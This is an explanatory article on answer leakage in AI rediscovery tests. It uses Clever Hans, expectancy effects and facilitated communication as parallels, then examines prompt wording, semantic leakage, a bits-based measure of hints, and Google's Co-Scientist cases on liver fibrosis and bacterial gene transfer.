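# Do AI discoveries depend on hints in the prompt?

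## What does it mean for a question to give away its answer?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The prompt is all the text and files that a user gives the model before it answers. A change of wording, an extra fact or an unstated assumption in the prompt can change the reply a lot. This is usually harmless or even useful, but it is a problem when people want to know whether the model found something out itself.

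Suppose a biologist has spent years working out how a certain gene gets from one species of bacterium into another, and hasn't yet published the answer. The biologist describes the puzzle to a model, asks for possible explanations, and finds the unpublished answer near the top of the list. Something similar happened when microbiologists tried Google's Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes scientific hypotheses. The model may have reasoned its way to the biologist's answer. But the biologist already knew the answer, and may have hinted at it through the choice of which facts to mention, which to leave out and what to call the puzzle. The biologist could have done this without intending to or realising it.

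Answer leakage here means that information about the answer reaches the model through the question or through the user's reactions to the model's replies. An informed questioner knows or strongly suspects the answer when writing the prompt or replying to the model. A naive questioner writes or delivers the prompt without knowing the answer. The biologist's exercise is a rediscovery test, in which the testers ask a model for a result that they already have but believe the model has not seen. Such tests are attractive because the testers can mark the reply at once, without further laboratory work, but the person best placed to mark it is usually the person who wrote the question.

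Psychologists ran into this difficulty long before there were computers, and the case they still cite involved a horse.

### Clever Hans

*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) gives the full record. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years in a Berlin courtyard teaching his horse Hans as one would teach small children, with pins, a counting frame and bits of carrot. By the summer of 1904, Hans could apparently do sums and fractions, name the day of the week for a given date, and spell words by tapping out the row and column of each letter in a table. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, though many people suspected a secret signal. One of these strangers, the zoologist Schillings, arrived sceptical but was regularly getting correct answers within a week.

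In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, set out only to learn whether the questioner was helping the horse on purpose. One member watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, while the circus manager, who knew how trainers signal to animals, watched the man as a whole. None of them saw a sign. Their report ruled out both tricks and unintentional signs of any familiar kind. Many readers concluded that the horse could think, though the commission had not said so.

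The commission tried keeping von Osten ignorant of part of the problem. Schillings gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten then came in, without knowing the number, and told Hans to do some arithmetic with it. In five trials Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. Von Osten could not have signalled a number he had never heard, but Pfungst later suggested that Hans was responding to someone who had stayed in the yard and still had the number in mind. He admitted he could not be sure. If he was right, the commission had kept the number from von Osten but overlooked the other people who knew it.

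Stumpf wanted a proper experiment, and Oskar Pfungst, a colleague at his institute, ran it that October and November, mostly inside a canvas tent that kept out the crowds. Pfungst varied two things. The first was whether the questioner knew the answer. He held up a numbered card that no person present could see and asked Hans to tap the number, then repeated the trial with the questioner looking at the card. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame the failures on the horse being tired or uncooperative. Keeping the answer from the questioner is a form of blinding, which means arranging a test so that people who could influence the result do not know the answer or which condition they are handling.

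| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst also varied whether the horse could see the questioner. With large blinders on, Hans could hear the questioner standing beside him but had to strain to see him. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials where he certainly saw the questioner, but in only 6% (two) of the 35 where he certainly did not. So he was relying on visual cues from someone who knew the answer.

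A smaller test in the same series may be the most telling, because Hans appeared to know only the letter positions that Pfungst knew. Pfungst asked Hans to spell three words from a letter table on which Pfungst knew only the positions of "a" and "s". Hans got those two letters right and every other letter wrong. Pfungst then looked up the positions for three new words, which took 32 numbers to spell, and Hans made no mistakes.

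The controls were easy to get wrong. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of the 108 trials with them, nobody could tell whether Hans had looked over the edge. He answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that the horse did not need to see. On another day, Hans named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, but the stable keeper was standing nearby and knew those days himself. When Pfungst moved to more distant dates, "both man and beast were hopelessly lost." Ordinary onlookers mattered much less. When twenty people knew the answers and only the questioner did not, Hans got 2 of 21 problems right.

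Hans was responding to small movements by the person questioning him. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, their tension eased, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. One observer timed the person while another timed the horse, and they mostly found that the jerk came first, although their early timings of von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, were inconsistent.

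Pfungst had better evidence than the stopwatches. Once he could control his own movements, he asked Hans for 13, stayed bent over until the horse had tapped 20 times, and got 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, held still until 14, and got 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort came out the same way. He could also start the horse tapping without asking a question, by stooping to write a note. A horse that fails when a cue is removed may have failed for another reason, such as being upset by the blinders. It is much harder to explain away a false cue that produces the matching false answer. This is a counterfactual test, in which the experimenter changes one input and checks whether the answer changes with it.

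Pfungst then took the horse's place in the laboratory. He had 25 people, some as young as five, stand beside him and concentrate on a number while he tapped with his right hand until he thought he saw a signal to stop. All but two made the same involuntary movement, which was rarely as large as a millimetre. With the better subjects he could tell both the number and how they had divided it up, such as 12 into 5, 5 and 2. In a second series he asked twelve people to think of one idea from a set of four or six, such as "up", "left" or "yes". He named the right one in 73% of 350 trials, while random guessing would have been right at most 25% of the time.

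He also found that the person reading the signals could influence the subject giving them. With one subject he answered by moving his arm, down for "right" and up for "left", and gave a made-up reason for doing so. Within seven trials, without realizing it, the man had begun to move his eyes down when he thought "right" and up when he thought "left".

None of these people were cheating. Schillings gave Hans signals for months and learned of it only when Pfungst explained. Count Eickstedt heard about the movements before working alone with the horse, and still could not detect them in himself. Pfungst did not notice his own until he had seen von Osten's. Pfungst judged that von Osten had deceived himself. Von Osten kept so strictly to his lesson plan that he never asked Hans for something the horse had not studied, such as the logarithm of 1000, so he never got a correct answer that would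 have made him suspicious. When Hans failed, von Osten blamed stubbornness. A questioner's good character and certainty are therefore very weak evidence that no answer leaked.

### Rats, pigs and assisted typing

Experimenters can also shape a result without passing on any answer. Robert Rosenthal, an American psychologist, began to study this in the late 1950s. *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes one of the early experiments. Twelve psychology students each received five rats of the same strain to train in a maze. Rosenthal told six of the students that their rats came from stock bred to be bright in mazes, and told the other six the reverse. The "bright" rats did better from the start, while some of the "dull" ones would not leave the starting position. On a questionnaire afterwards, the students with "bright" rats reported being friendlier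 to their animals and handling them more, and more gently, than the other students did.

A second experiment used Skinner boxes, cages in which a rat presses a lever for a reward. Born (2024) reviews the numbers in *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*. The groups were too small for any single comparison to mean much, but five classes repeated the exercise, and the pooled difference had a p-value of 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifty. This is respectable evidence, but much weaker than Pfungst's. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, report that neither rat study showed signs that students had falsified their results.

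They also summarise a pooled analysis of 345 experiments on expectancy by Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin. If expectations had no effect, about 5% of such studies should reach the usual threshold of significance in the predicted direction, but 73% of animal learning studies and 22% of reaction time studies did. The average size of the effect varied even more, from 0.14 standard deviations in laboratory interviews to 1.73 in animal learning. Rosenthal had an obvious stake in the outcome, but the spread is still informative. Expectation can have a very large effect or almost none, depending on how far the set-up allows it to influence the results.

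The students treated the rats better without telling them which way to turn, a bit like a user who takes more trouble over a model that they expect to succeed. Expectation can also act later, when someone reads the result. Born describes an experiment in which 157 veterinary students scored two videos of pigs for friendly and hostile behaviour, believing that one video showed pigs bred to be sociable. The videos were the same footage, apart from mirroring and a slight change in brightness, but the students recorded more friendly acts and fewer hostile ones among the "sociable" pigs. An expert who already has a finished theory in mind runs the same risk of seeing it in a model's loosely worded reply.

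Facilitated communication raises the same problem as Clever Hans, with far more at stake. In this method, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a person with little or no speech, often someone autistic, while they type. Some people who had never shown any sign of literacy began to produce fluent messages, which raised the question of whether they or their facilitators were writing them.

Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and colleagues (1993), in the journal *Mental Retardation*, tested the 12 most competent users of facilitated communication at an institution for autistic people, together with 9 of their facilitators. Participants were asked to type the name of a familiar object in a picture. In one condition the facilitator did not know what the picture was, and in another the participant typed without help. In the third, the participant and facilitator each saw a picture at the same moment,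 sometimes the same one and sometimes not. A T-shaped screen kept each from seeing the other's picture, according to Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*. When the two pictures differed, the only pictures the pairs named correctly were the facilitators'.

Using two different pictures makes this design stronger than a plain screen. If the facilitator sees nothing and the typing fails, a defender of the method can say that the participant was nervous or out of practice. But if the typed word names an object that only the facilitator could see, while the participant was looking at a different one, nerves or lack of practice would not explain the result. The same logic applies to Pfungst's asking for 13 and getting 20.

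Training did not make the method work either. Eberlin, McConnachie, Ibel and colleagues (1993), in the *Journal of Autism and Developmental Disorders*, tested 21 people before they tried facilitation, when they started, and after 20 hours of training. In both facilitated tests, screening kept the facilitators from seeing or hearing the questions. No participant showed unexpected literacy, though some facilitators had reported new abilities during the training sessions. The facilitators seem to have been as honest as the people who questioned Hans. Saloviita and colleagues cite reports that facilitators are unaware of writing the messages and are surprised when they see the evidence.

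### How far the comparison with language models goes

An expert running a rediscovery test is in much the same position as von Osten. The expert knows the answer, wants to see the AI produce it, and has to write the question. Choosing the relevant facts for a prompt is easy once you know which facts turned out to be relevant, and it doesn't feel like giving a hint. So it is reasonable to worry that a question gives away its answer even before examining a particular case, and even if everyone involved is honest.

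"Clever Hans" has another meaning in AI research. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses the term for models that learn to rely on irrelevant features of their training data. Its running example is a program that should tell waterbirds from landbirds but instead learns to check for water in the background. That flaw develops during training, whereas answer leakage happens later, when someone writes a prompt, and could affect even a model without such flaws.

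Disputes about hints in AI prompts should be easier to settle than the dispute about Hans the horse, provided that somebody publishes the prompt. Hans's cue was a tiny movement that vanished at once, and it took a trained observer to catch it. A prompt is written text, so anyone who has it can read it, pass it to a colleague who does not know the answer, or cut a suspicious sentence and ask the same model again in a fresh conversation. Pfungst could not erase Hans's memory between tests. Reading the prompt may not be enough, though, because a reader can see the facts that the expert included but cannot easily tell which ones the expert left out.

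The timing also differs. Pfungst found that asking Hans the question was unnecessary, because the useful signal, the questioner's raised head, came while the horse was tapping. A user who sends a single prompt and waits contributes everything before the model starts writing, so they can't signal when it has reached the right answer. A long conversation, in which the user reacts to one suggestion after another, is much closer to what happened with Hans.

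Hans and a language model differ most in what they were supposed to do. Hans was supposed to work out the sum without relying on anyone's posture, so showing that he used posture was enough to refute the claim made for him. A model is supposed to use the text of its prompt. Any question carries some information about its answer, and a good scientific question often narrows the field a great deal, so showing that a model's answer depends on the prompt proves very little. It is more useful to compare how the model does on that prompt with how it does on one written by a competent questioner who did not know the answer. Without his cue, Hans fell to a level that Pfungst attributed to luck. A language model may still get the answer without the hint, which would show that it did not need the hint.

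## How much of an answer can a question carry?

An expert can give away most of an answer without stating it. In an invented example, trout in one mountain lake contain four times as much mercury as trout in another lake ten kilometres away, and an ecologist spent three years finding out why. Beavers had returned to the valley above the first lake and dammed the stream, flooding the soil. Bacteria in the waterlogged soil turned mercury into methylmercury, a form that builds up in animals, and the stream carried it down to the fish.

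Someone who did not know this might ask a model: "Trout in one mountain lake contain four times as much mercury as trout in a similar lake nearby. What could explain the difference?" This prompt is neutral, meaning that it leaves out the suspected hints. A prompt is leading if its wording, choice of facts or assumptions make one answer more likely. The ecologist could turn the neutral prompt into a very leading one in small steps, without writing anything false.

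### From a neutral question to a leading one

The ecologist might begin by writing "methylmercury" where an outsider would write "mercury". The technical word is more accurate, but it gives away part of the answer. It draws attention to how mercury changes form, which happens mostly in wet places without oxygen, rather than to the mines and chimneys that mercury comes from.

The question could become "What changed upstream?", which assumes that something changed and that it happened upstream. An outsider would still have to consider whether the trout in the first lake are older or eat different food, or whether the two lakes have always differed.

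The background facts in a question can also hint at the answer. The ecologist knows hundreds of things about the valley, including its rock and its rainfall, and chooses to mention that beavers returned six years ago. A model doesn't need much insight to guess that the beavers, the only animals mentioned besides the trout, have something to do with the answer.

There is also an abandoned silver mine above the first lake. The ecologist spent a year on it before finding that no mercury was coming out of it. An outsider with a map would mention the mine, and a model would probably rank it first among the possible sources. The ecologist leaves the mine out of the prompt because it turned out not to matter, which keeps the model from making the same year-long mistake.

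The ecologist might add that the team has found the cause. Nobody working on the open problem could say so, because the difference might come from an unlucky sample of fish or from ten small causes at once. Models may readily ignore such possibilities. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 language models propose hypotheses for puzzles from recent preprints. Every model suggested no effect or no relationship less often than the human authors did. Testers who pick only puzzles with a known, positive answer will never see any harm from this habit.

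Finally, the ecologist can ask for the answer in a particular form, such as "Name the animal and the process." That rules out the mine, the weather and the age of the fish. The whole prompt now reads: "Beavers returned to the valley above a mountain lake six years ago. Trout there contain four times as much methylmercury as trout in a similar lake nearby. We have found the cause. What changed upstream? Name the animal and the process." The model still has to think of the flooded soil and the bacteria, but not much else.

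In mathematics, the opening of an expert's solution can serve as a similar hint. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment with advanced problems that models had solved in their original form but failed once the surface wording or notation changed. The experimenters posed the changed problems again, with and without the opening of an expert's solution, cut off at the first equation. Across four models, 90 attempts succeeded only with the opening and 28 only without it. A close reading of 12 cases suggested that the opening most often helped by committing the model to a particular form of solution, which it could then verify rather than having to discover. The openings made no clear difference on variants that changed more than the surface of the problem.

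People who build tests of scientific discovery already try to remove such hints. In *MOOSE-Chem*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked models to recover the hypotheses of 51 chemistry papers from a research question and, optionally, a short survey of earlier work. They also prepared a "strict" version of both, because an insightful question can hint at the general direction of the hypothesis, and many hypotheses make only small changes to methods the survey covers. Bao and colleagues had far too many papers to do this by hand, so they used software to discard any puzzle or background containing a sentence too close in meaning to the paper's hypothesis. They set the threshold for "too close" using 20,000 deliberate rephrasings. Such a filter should catch a question that restates its answer, but it cannot catch a hint like the missing silver mine.

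### Words that steer without informing

A word in the prompt can also influence a model without telling it anything relevant. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* It differs from answer leakage because the word need not relate to the right answer, and there may be no right answer. When GPT-4o had to fill in the job of a man described as liking yellow, it made him a school bus driver. A man who liked koalas was given eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food.

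Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control that left out the extra word, such as "yellow" or "koalas". They counted how often the reply to the full prompt was closer in meaning to that word than the reply to the control. Without leakage, this would happen 50% of the time. Across 13 models and three ways of measuring closeness, the average rates ranged from 61.2% to 85.5%.

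A person's tastes may be at least weak evidence about the rest of their life, so Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, also tested prompts that describe one person's taste and ask about someone else. For example, the prompt says that Henry likes koalas, and the model has to fill in Michael's favourite food. All nine models still leaked, and four of them leaked more than when the sentences were about the same person. Chen and colleagues also had models guess the gender of someone who had only walked past something, such as a cosmetics store. When the scene included stereotypically female things, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%.

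The effect persists in newer models. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a single word and asked for a short story. The same model then saw two stories and had to pick the one whose prompt had included a particular word. Guessing would be right half the time. When the prompt only supplied the word, four of the five main models picked correctly in 97–100% of trials. When the prompt also told the writer to keep the word secret, the word never appeared in a story, yet the best score was 79%. The models could not identify the word from short jokes, because several of them told the same stock joke whatever the word was.

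Stray words seem to matter most when a model has many acceptable ways to continue. A request for hypotheses is more like a story than a stock joke in this way, although none of these experiments posed a scientific question. A stray word could also lead a model away from the right answer, but an expert's stray words are unlikely to be random. Someone who has thought about dams for three years might well write that mercury is "pooling" in the trout.

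### Measuring a hint in bits

If the testers can run a model many times, they can put a number on a hint:

hint in bits = log₂ [ P(answer | expert's prompt) ÷ P(answer | neutral prompt) ]

Here P(answer | prompt) is the probability that the model gives the right answer given that prompt. The testers estimate it by asking the same question in many fresh conversations and counting the right answers. For each bit, the expert's prompt doubles the chance of a right answer.

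Suppose a model explains the mercury correctly in 2 of 100 runs with the neutral prompt and in 64 of 100 with the ecologist's prompt. The hint makes a correct answer 32 times as likely, which is five doublings, so it supplies 5 bits. Making the answer certain would take a fiftyfold increase, from 2% to 100%, which is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. The ecologist's prompt therefore supplies 5 of the 5.6 bits needed.

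The bits can also be added together when the ecologist changes the prompt one step at a time. If adding "methylmercury" raises the hits from 2 to 8, mentioning the beavers raises them to 32, and including the requested form raises them to 64, the steps contribute 2, 2 and 1 bits, for a total of 5. A different order could give each step a different value, since the requested form may contribute much less when the prompt doesn't yet mention the beavers.

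These numbers are illustrative, and the result would depend on the model. A stronger model might answer the neutral question correctly in 32 of 100 runs. If it also reached 64 with the ecologist's prompt, that prompt would add only 1 bit. The result depends just as much on the choice of neutral prompt. A local angler who knew nothing about methylmercury might still mention the beavers, and if that version scored 16, the ecologist's prompt would add 2 bits. A version that mentioned the silver mine might score 1, and the ecologist's prompt would then add 6 bits. Anyone who reports a hint in bits therefore has to publish both prompts.

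The estimate is also imprecise when hits are rare. Two hits in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, so the hint could carry roughly 3 to 8 bits. If the neutral prompt produces no hits, the formula gives no finite figure, and the testers need more runs.

*MOOSE-Chem* helps to explain how a few words can supply so much of an answer. Yang and colleagues split the chance of reaching a hypothesis into the chance of finding a useful piece of outside knowledge and the chance of combining it correctly with the background. One example is the invention of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The background is a stack of simple statistical models, and the missing piece is the chain rule from calculus. If, say, a model has a 1 in 25 chance of thinking of the chain rule and then a 1 in 2 chance of using it correctly, it succeeds 2% of the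 time. A question that mentions the chain rule removes the first step and raises the chance to 50%, so those two words supply about 4.6 bits. Yang and colleagues expect that even someone who had the chain rule might need several attempts to use it correctly.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes a related measure for text that people write with AI. It divides the information that the output shares with the person's input by the total information in the output. In the lake example, with the neutral prompt as the starting point, the same arithmetic gives 5 divided by 5.6, or about 89%. This figure measures how far the prompt narrowed the possibilities for this particular model, not the ecologist's share of the work. A weaker model might have produced nothing useful from the same prompt.

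### An expert's prompt about liver fibrosis

Google's Co-Scientist produced one of its best-known results from a prompt that contained expert knowledge. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. He told Dolan (2025), in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that the work used a single "carefully prepared" prompt. The prompt named the area to explore, epigenomic effects in liver fibrosis, which are chemical changes that alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. It also named the experimental method, which used his laboratory's hepatic organoids, tiny liver-like tissues grown from stem cells.

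The prompt's focus on epigenomics narrowed the search a great deal, because that field has fairly few well-known drug targets. A neutral prompt would have asked for drugs against liver fibrosis and left the system to choose among inflammation, metabolism, cell signalling and everything else that affects the liver.

Co-Scientist then supplied the particular targets, according to *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025). It proposed blocking three kinds of protein that help control gene activity: histone deacetylases, DNMT1 and BRD4. It also suggested ways to test them, including measuring gene activity in single cells and mapping which stretches of DNA were accessible, and the team adopted both. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced fibrosis in the organoids without poisoning them. One of these drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer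 drug. The DNMT1 drug did not reduce fibrosis and was toxic.

Peltz also chose two targets himself from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4, and drugs against them failed. His targets were epigenomic too, so the hint about the area cannot explain why the system's suggestions did better than his. But comparing three suggestions with two is a very small test. The published accounts also differ on who chose the three. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that Peltz asked for three candidates, while *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses.

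Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, also quotes a critic who questions the drugs' novelty. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics called their effect against fibrosis "well established" and said "There is nothing new here". Peltz told Dolan that he had found only two studies directly investigating vorinostat for liver fibrosis, among more than 180,000 papers on the disease. Guan and colleagues cite earlier evidence from rodents, so O'Reilly had a point, but "well established" seems too strong for vorinostat.

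Peltz knew the field but not the answer. His own choices failed, and he told Dolan that the output surprised him. His prompt could point to a promising area, but it could not have contained a hint based on the results, because there were none yet. Nobody can say how many bits of information the word "epigenomic" supplied. Measuring that would require many runs with and without the word, and the paper is based on one response to one prompt.

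### Medical cases in the words of doctors and the public

A much larger study compared how models respond to an expert's description of a problem and to messages from people who do not know the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical cases and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions for each case.

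Each participant read up to two cases and had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind the choice. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the doctors' full text directly to the same three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
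|---|---|---|
| Models given the doctors' text | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The participants without an assigned model did better at naming conditions than those with one, and about equally well at choosing what to do.

The doctors' wording probably explains part of the gap. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The participant added further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which led the model in a direction they had chosen. The doctors' cases included irrelevant details about the patient's life, but the doctors had made sure that a trained reader could tell what to do.

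The rest of the gap arose after the models had replied. They mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model (about 69% on average). So roughly 26 percentage points of the gap arose before a relevant condition came up, and at least 34 more arose between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models typically suggested a couple of conditions, most of them wrong, and participants were poor at telling which to keep.

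The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model focused on a term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia", which looks rather like semantic leakage. Bean and colleagues collected the conversations in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for details a patient has left out.

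The models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time when they had only the participants' messages, and 94.9% of the time with the doctors' text. That advantage is less than half a bit, because the models usually succeeded without the doctors' text. The comparison is rough, since it sets a conversation against a single prompt, but it shows that a hint can make a large practical difference even if it adds few bits, and that expert wording can help much less when the question is already easy for the model.

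### Good questions are part of research

Many scientists would see nothing suspicious in an expert's question. Choosing what to ask is a large part of research, and a system that answers expert questions well is doing what its users want. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) opens with the mathematician Richard Hamming's well-known challenge to his colleagues to name the important problems in their field. The paper argues that research is held up before the answering stage, because somebody first has to notice that a question is worth asking. Peltz told Dolan that AI output is most valuable to experts in the area, who can judge and use it. Even Yang and colleagues, who wrote stricter questions to avoid hints, accept that scientists' questions will sometimes contain deep insights.

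This is a good defence of the collaboration. If vorinostat turns out to help patients, it will not matter to them whether Peltz or the software thought of epigenomics. But it doesn't show what the model can do alone. A company deciding whether to run such a system without an expert like Peltz needs to know how it performs on questions from other sources, such as a less experienced scientist or another AI system. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* tests the second possibility by generating research questions from evidence published before 2021 and checking them against later work. Researchers took up all of the questions between 2021 and 2026 and answered two. Being taken up is a fairly generous standard, but it lets researchers test a system's questions as well as its answers.

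The defence is also weaker for rediscovery tests, such as the one in which Co-Scientist proposed an unpublished explanation of how genes spread between bacteria. Peltz wrote his prompt before anyone had tested the drugs in his organoids, so any insight in it was available to a scientist at that stage. The ecologist's prompt contains more than that, because three years earlier neither the ecologist nor even the most brilliant colleague could have known to leave out the silver mine.

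## Did the question give Google's Co-Scientist its answer about bacterial genes?

Google's Co-Scientist became widely known in February 2025 for reaching in two days an explanation that microbiologists at Imperial College London had spent years working out and had not yet published. Two of them, José Penadés and Tiago Costa, posed the question and already knew the answer. Judging how much of the answer they gave away requires a little biology and some knowledge of what the laboratory had already published.

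### Virus heads without tails

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Its head, or capsid, is a protein shell packed with DNA. Its tail attaches to a bacterium and lets the DNA in. Biologists have known for many years that the tail determines which species a phage can infect, because a given tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria.

Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or PICIs, which need phages to travel. A PICI lies dormant in the bacterium's DNA until a suitable phage becomes active in the cell. The island then copies itself, and the copies leave in virus particles built mostly from the phage's parts. By about 2010 Penadés had found an unusual family, the capsid-forming PICIs or cf-PICIs, that makes its own heads. These heads are small, with room for an island's 10,000 to 15,000 letters of DNA but not for a phage's,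 which has about 45,000. The family has no genes for a tail, so it has to get one from a phage.

The puzzle was how one family of islands, the cf-PICIs, got into many species of bacteria if most tails fit only a few hosts. The question matters for medicine because the islands can carry genes for antibiotic resistance.

The title of a paper the Imperial group published in 2023 already said that the family "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". At the time, the group assumed that the island picked up its tail inside the infected cell, so that a burst cell released only complete particles, as with an ordinary phage.

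In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés and Costa describe how they got past this assumption. In the bacterium *Klebsiella* they could switch an island on and collect plenty of heads packed with its DNA, but the DNA never reached another cell. They supposed that the receiving bacteria lacked the right surface for the tail, so they tried one strain after another. In *E. coli* a little DNA did get across. A student was deleting the dormant phages from that strain one by one and found that removing one of them stopped the transfer completely, although the island still switched on. So one phage was activating the island and a different one was supplying the tails.

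Penadés recalls that everything went very quickly after that. Bursting cells release heads that are full of island DNA but have no tails. Phages make more tails than they use, and the spare ones float outside the cells. A head can join one of these tails, and a tail from a different phage will take the same kind of head into a different species. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* gives the experimental paper's title as *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, a reference to these combined heads and tails.

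### What the team asked

The test came about almost by accident. The Fleming Initiative at Imperial had put the college in touch with Google, which wanted scientists to try its new system. Costa began with a question from his own field, conjugation, in which bacteria pass DNA directly to one another. For 70 years, nobody has known exactly how conjugation starts. Co-Scientist returned five hypotheses that impressed him, but testing even the first would have taken months. Penadés, who was at the meeting, realized they could test the system faster by asking about something the two laboratories had already solved.

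Costa is confident that the system could not have read the manuscript, because the researchers had kept the solution secret. They wanted to patent it, since heads that can attach to many kinds of tail might one day carry DNA into whichever bacteria a doctor wants to attack.

Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* confirms that the researchers designed the question themselves, on a topic they had been thinking about for over ten years. They supplied the question and some background, but none of their unpublished data. According to *New Scientist*, the background included the 2023 paper on how the islands take phage tails. In *Nature* in May 2026, Gottweis and colleagues described all this as "only minimal background information". That understates it, because the paper's subject is close to the answer, which is that the islands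 take tails from different phages.

The same paper states both that Co-Scientist reached the answer "independently" and that all three of its laboratory validations, which also covered leukaemia and liver fibrosis, had an expert in the loop. Penadés and Costa, who are among the paper's authors, told the podcast that no money had changed hands.

Co-Scientist returned five ranked hypotheses and listed real papers in support of each. The first, with about 15 papers, was that the heads interact with tails from different phages, which lets the islands enter more species. Co-Scientist also recommended studying the adapter and the connector, two proteins that join a head to a tail. This impressed Penadés because his group knew from genetic experiments that swapping those two proteins changes which tails can attach to a head.

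Co-Scientist also suggested that the islands might travel by conjugation, with no phage involved. Neither Penadés nor Costa had thought of that, even though conjugation is Costa's speciality, and nor had a colleague they wrote to at the Pasteur Institute who studies both subjects. The laboratory has since begun to test it. Another suggestion was that proteins on the head might attach directly to a bacterium, without a tail, but the team's experiments had already ruled this out. Some ideas were reasonable but would have applied equally to other kinds of PICI, so they did not explain what was special about this family.

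### How close the answer came

Gottweis and colleagues write in *Nature* that Co-Scientist's top hypothesis "precisely matched the primary discovery" of the laboratory study. But Penadés calls the output "just the final picture" and says it lacked many of the new ideas in the experimental paper.

| Part of the explanation | Published before the test? | In Co-Scientist's output? |
|---|---|---|
| cf-PICIs make heads and take tails from phages | Yes | Yes |
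| The tail determines which species a particle can enter | Yes | Yes |
| Using tails from different phages lets the islands into different species | No | Yes |
| Heads leave the cell without tails and join free ones outside | No | No |

The free tails outside the cell, in the last row, explain how a head can get a tail that fits a new species. The human researchers had missed this for years. A phage that grows in one species normally has a tail that fits that species, so tails that fit a second species are made mostly inside cells of the second species, while the head is in a cell of the first. If a head could only pick up a tail before leaving its cell, it would rarely meet one that fits another species.

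The team noticed that Co-Scientist's first answer did not say where the head and tail meet, and asked a follow-up question about how such particles could form. "The reply was crap," Penadés told The Cognitive Revolution. He concluded that the system did not really understand the process and had only joined up facts that fitted. New Scientist suggested that Co-Scientist may have got the right answer because it overlooked the belief that had held the humans back, that heads and tails must meet in the same cell. Because the first answer left the meeting place open, it is as consistent with that suggestion as with real insight.

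Whether this counts as a rediscovery depends on what the answer had to include. If "different tails" was enough, Co-Scientist gave the full answer. If it also had to explain how an island gets from one species to another, Co-Scientist gave perhaps half. The people judging the answer knew the whole mechanism, so they could easily have filled in the missing half without noticing. Penadés seems to have avoided this fairly well, since most of what is known about the gaps comes from him.

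Comparing the system's two days with the team's many years is also misleading. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* opens its account of the episode by saying that the team took most of a decade to solve the problem. Much of that time went on experiments, which the system did not do. Some of it was due to caution. Penadés was almost ready to publish the family in 2010, but Richard Novick, who discovered the first PICI, advised him to wait because other biologists would mistake the islands for broken phages. Costa guesses that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved six months to a year of laboratory work. That would still be very useful, but he readily admits that it is hard to say afterwards which failed experiments the team would have skipped.

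### Looking for hints in the question

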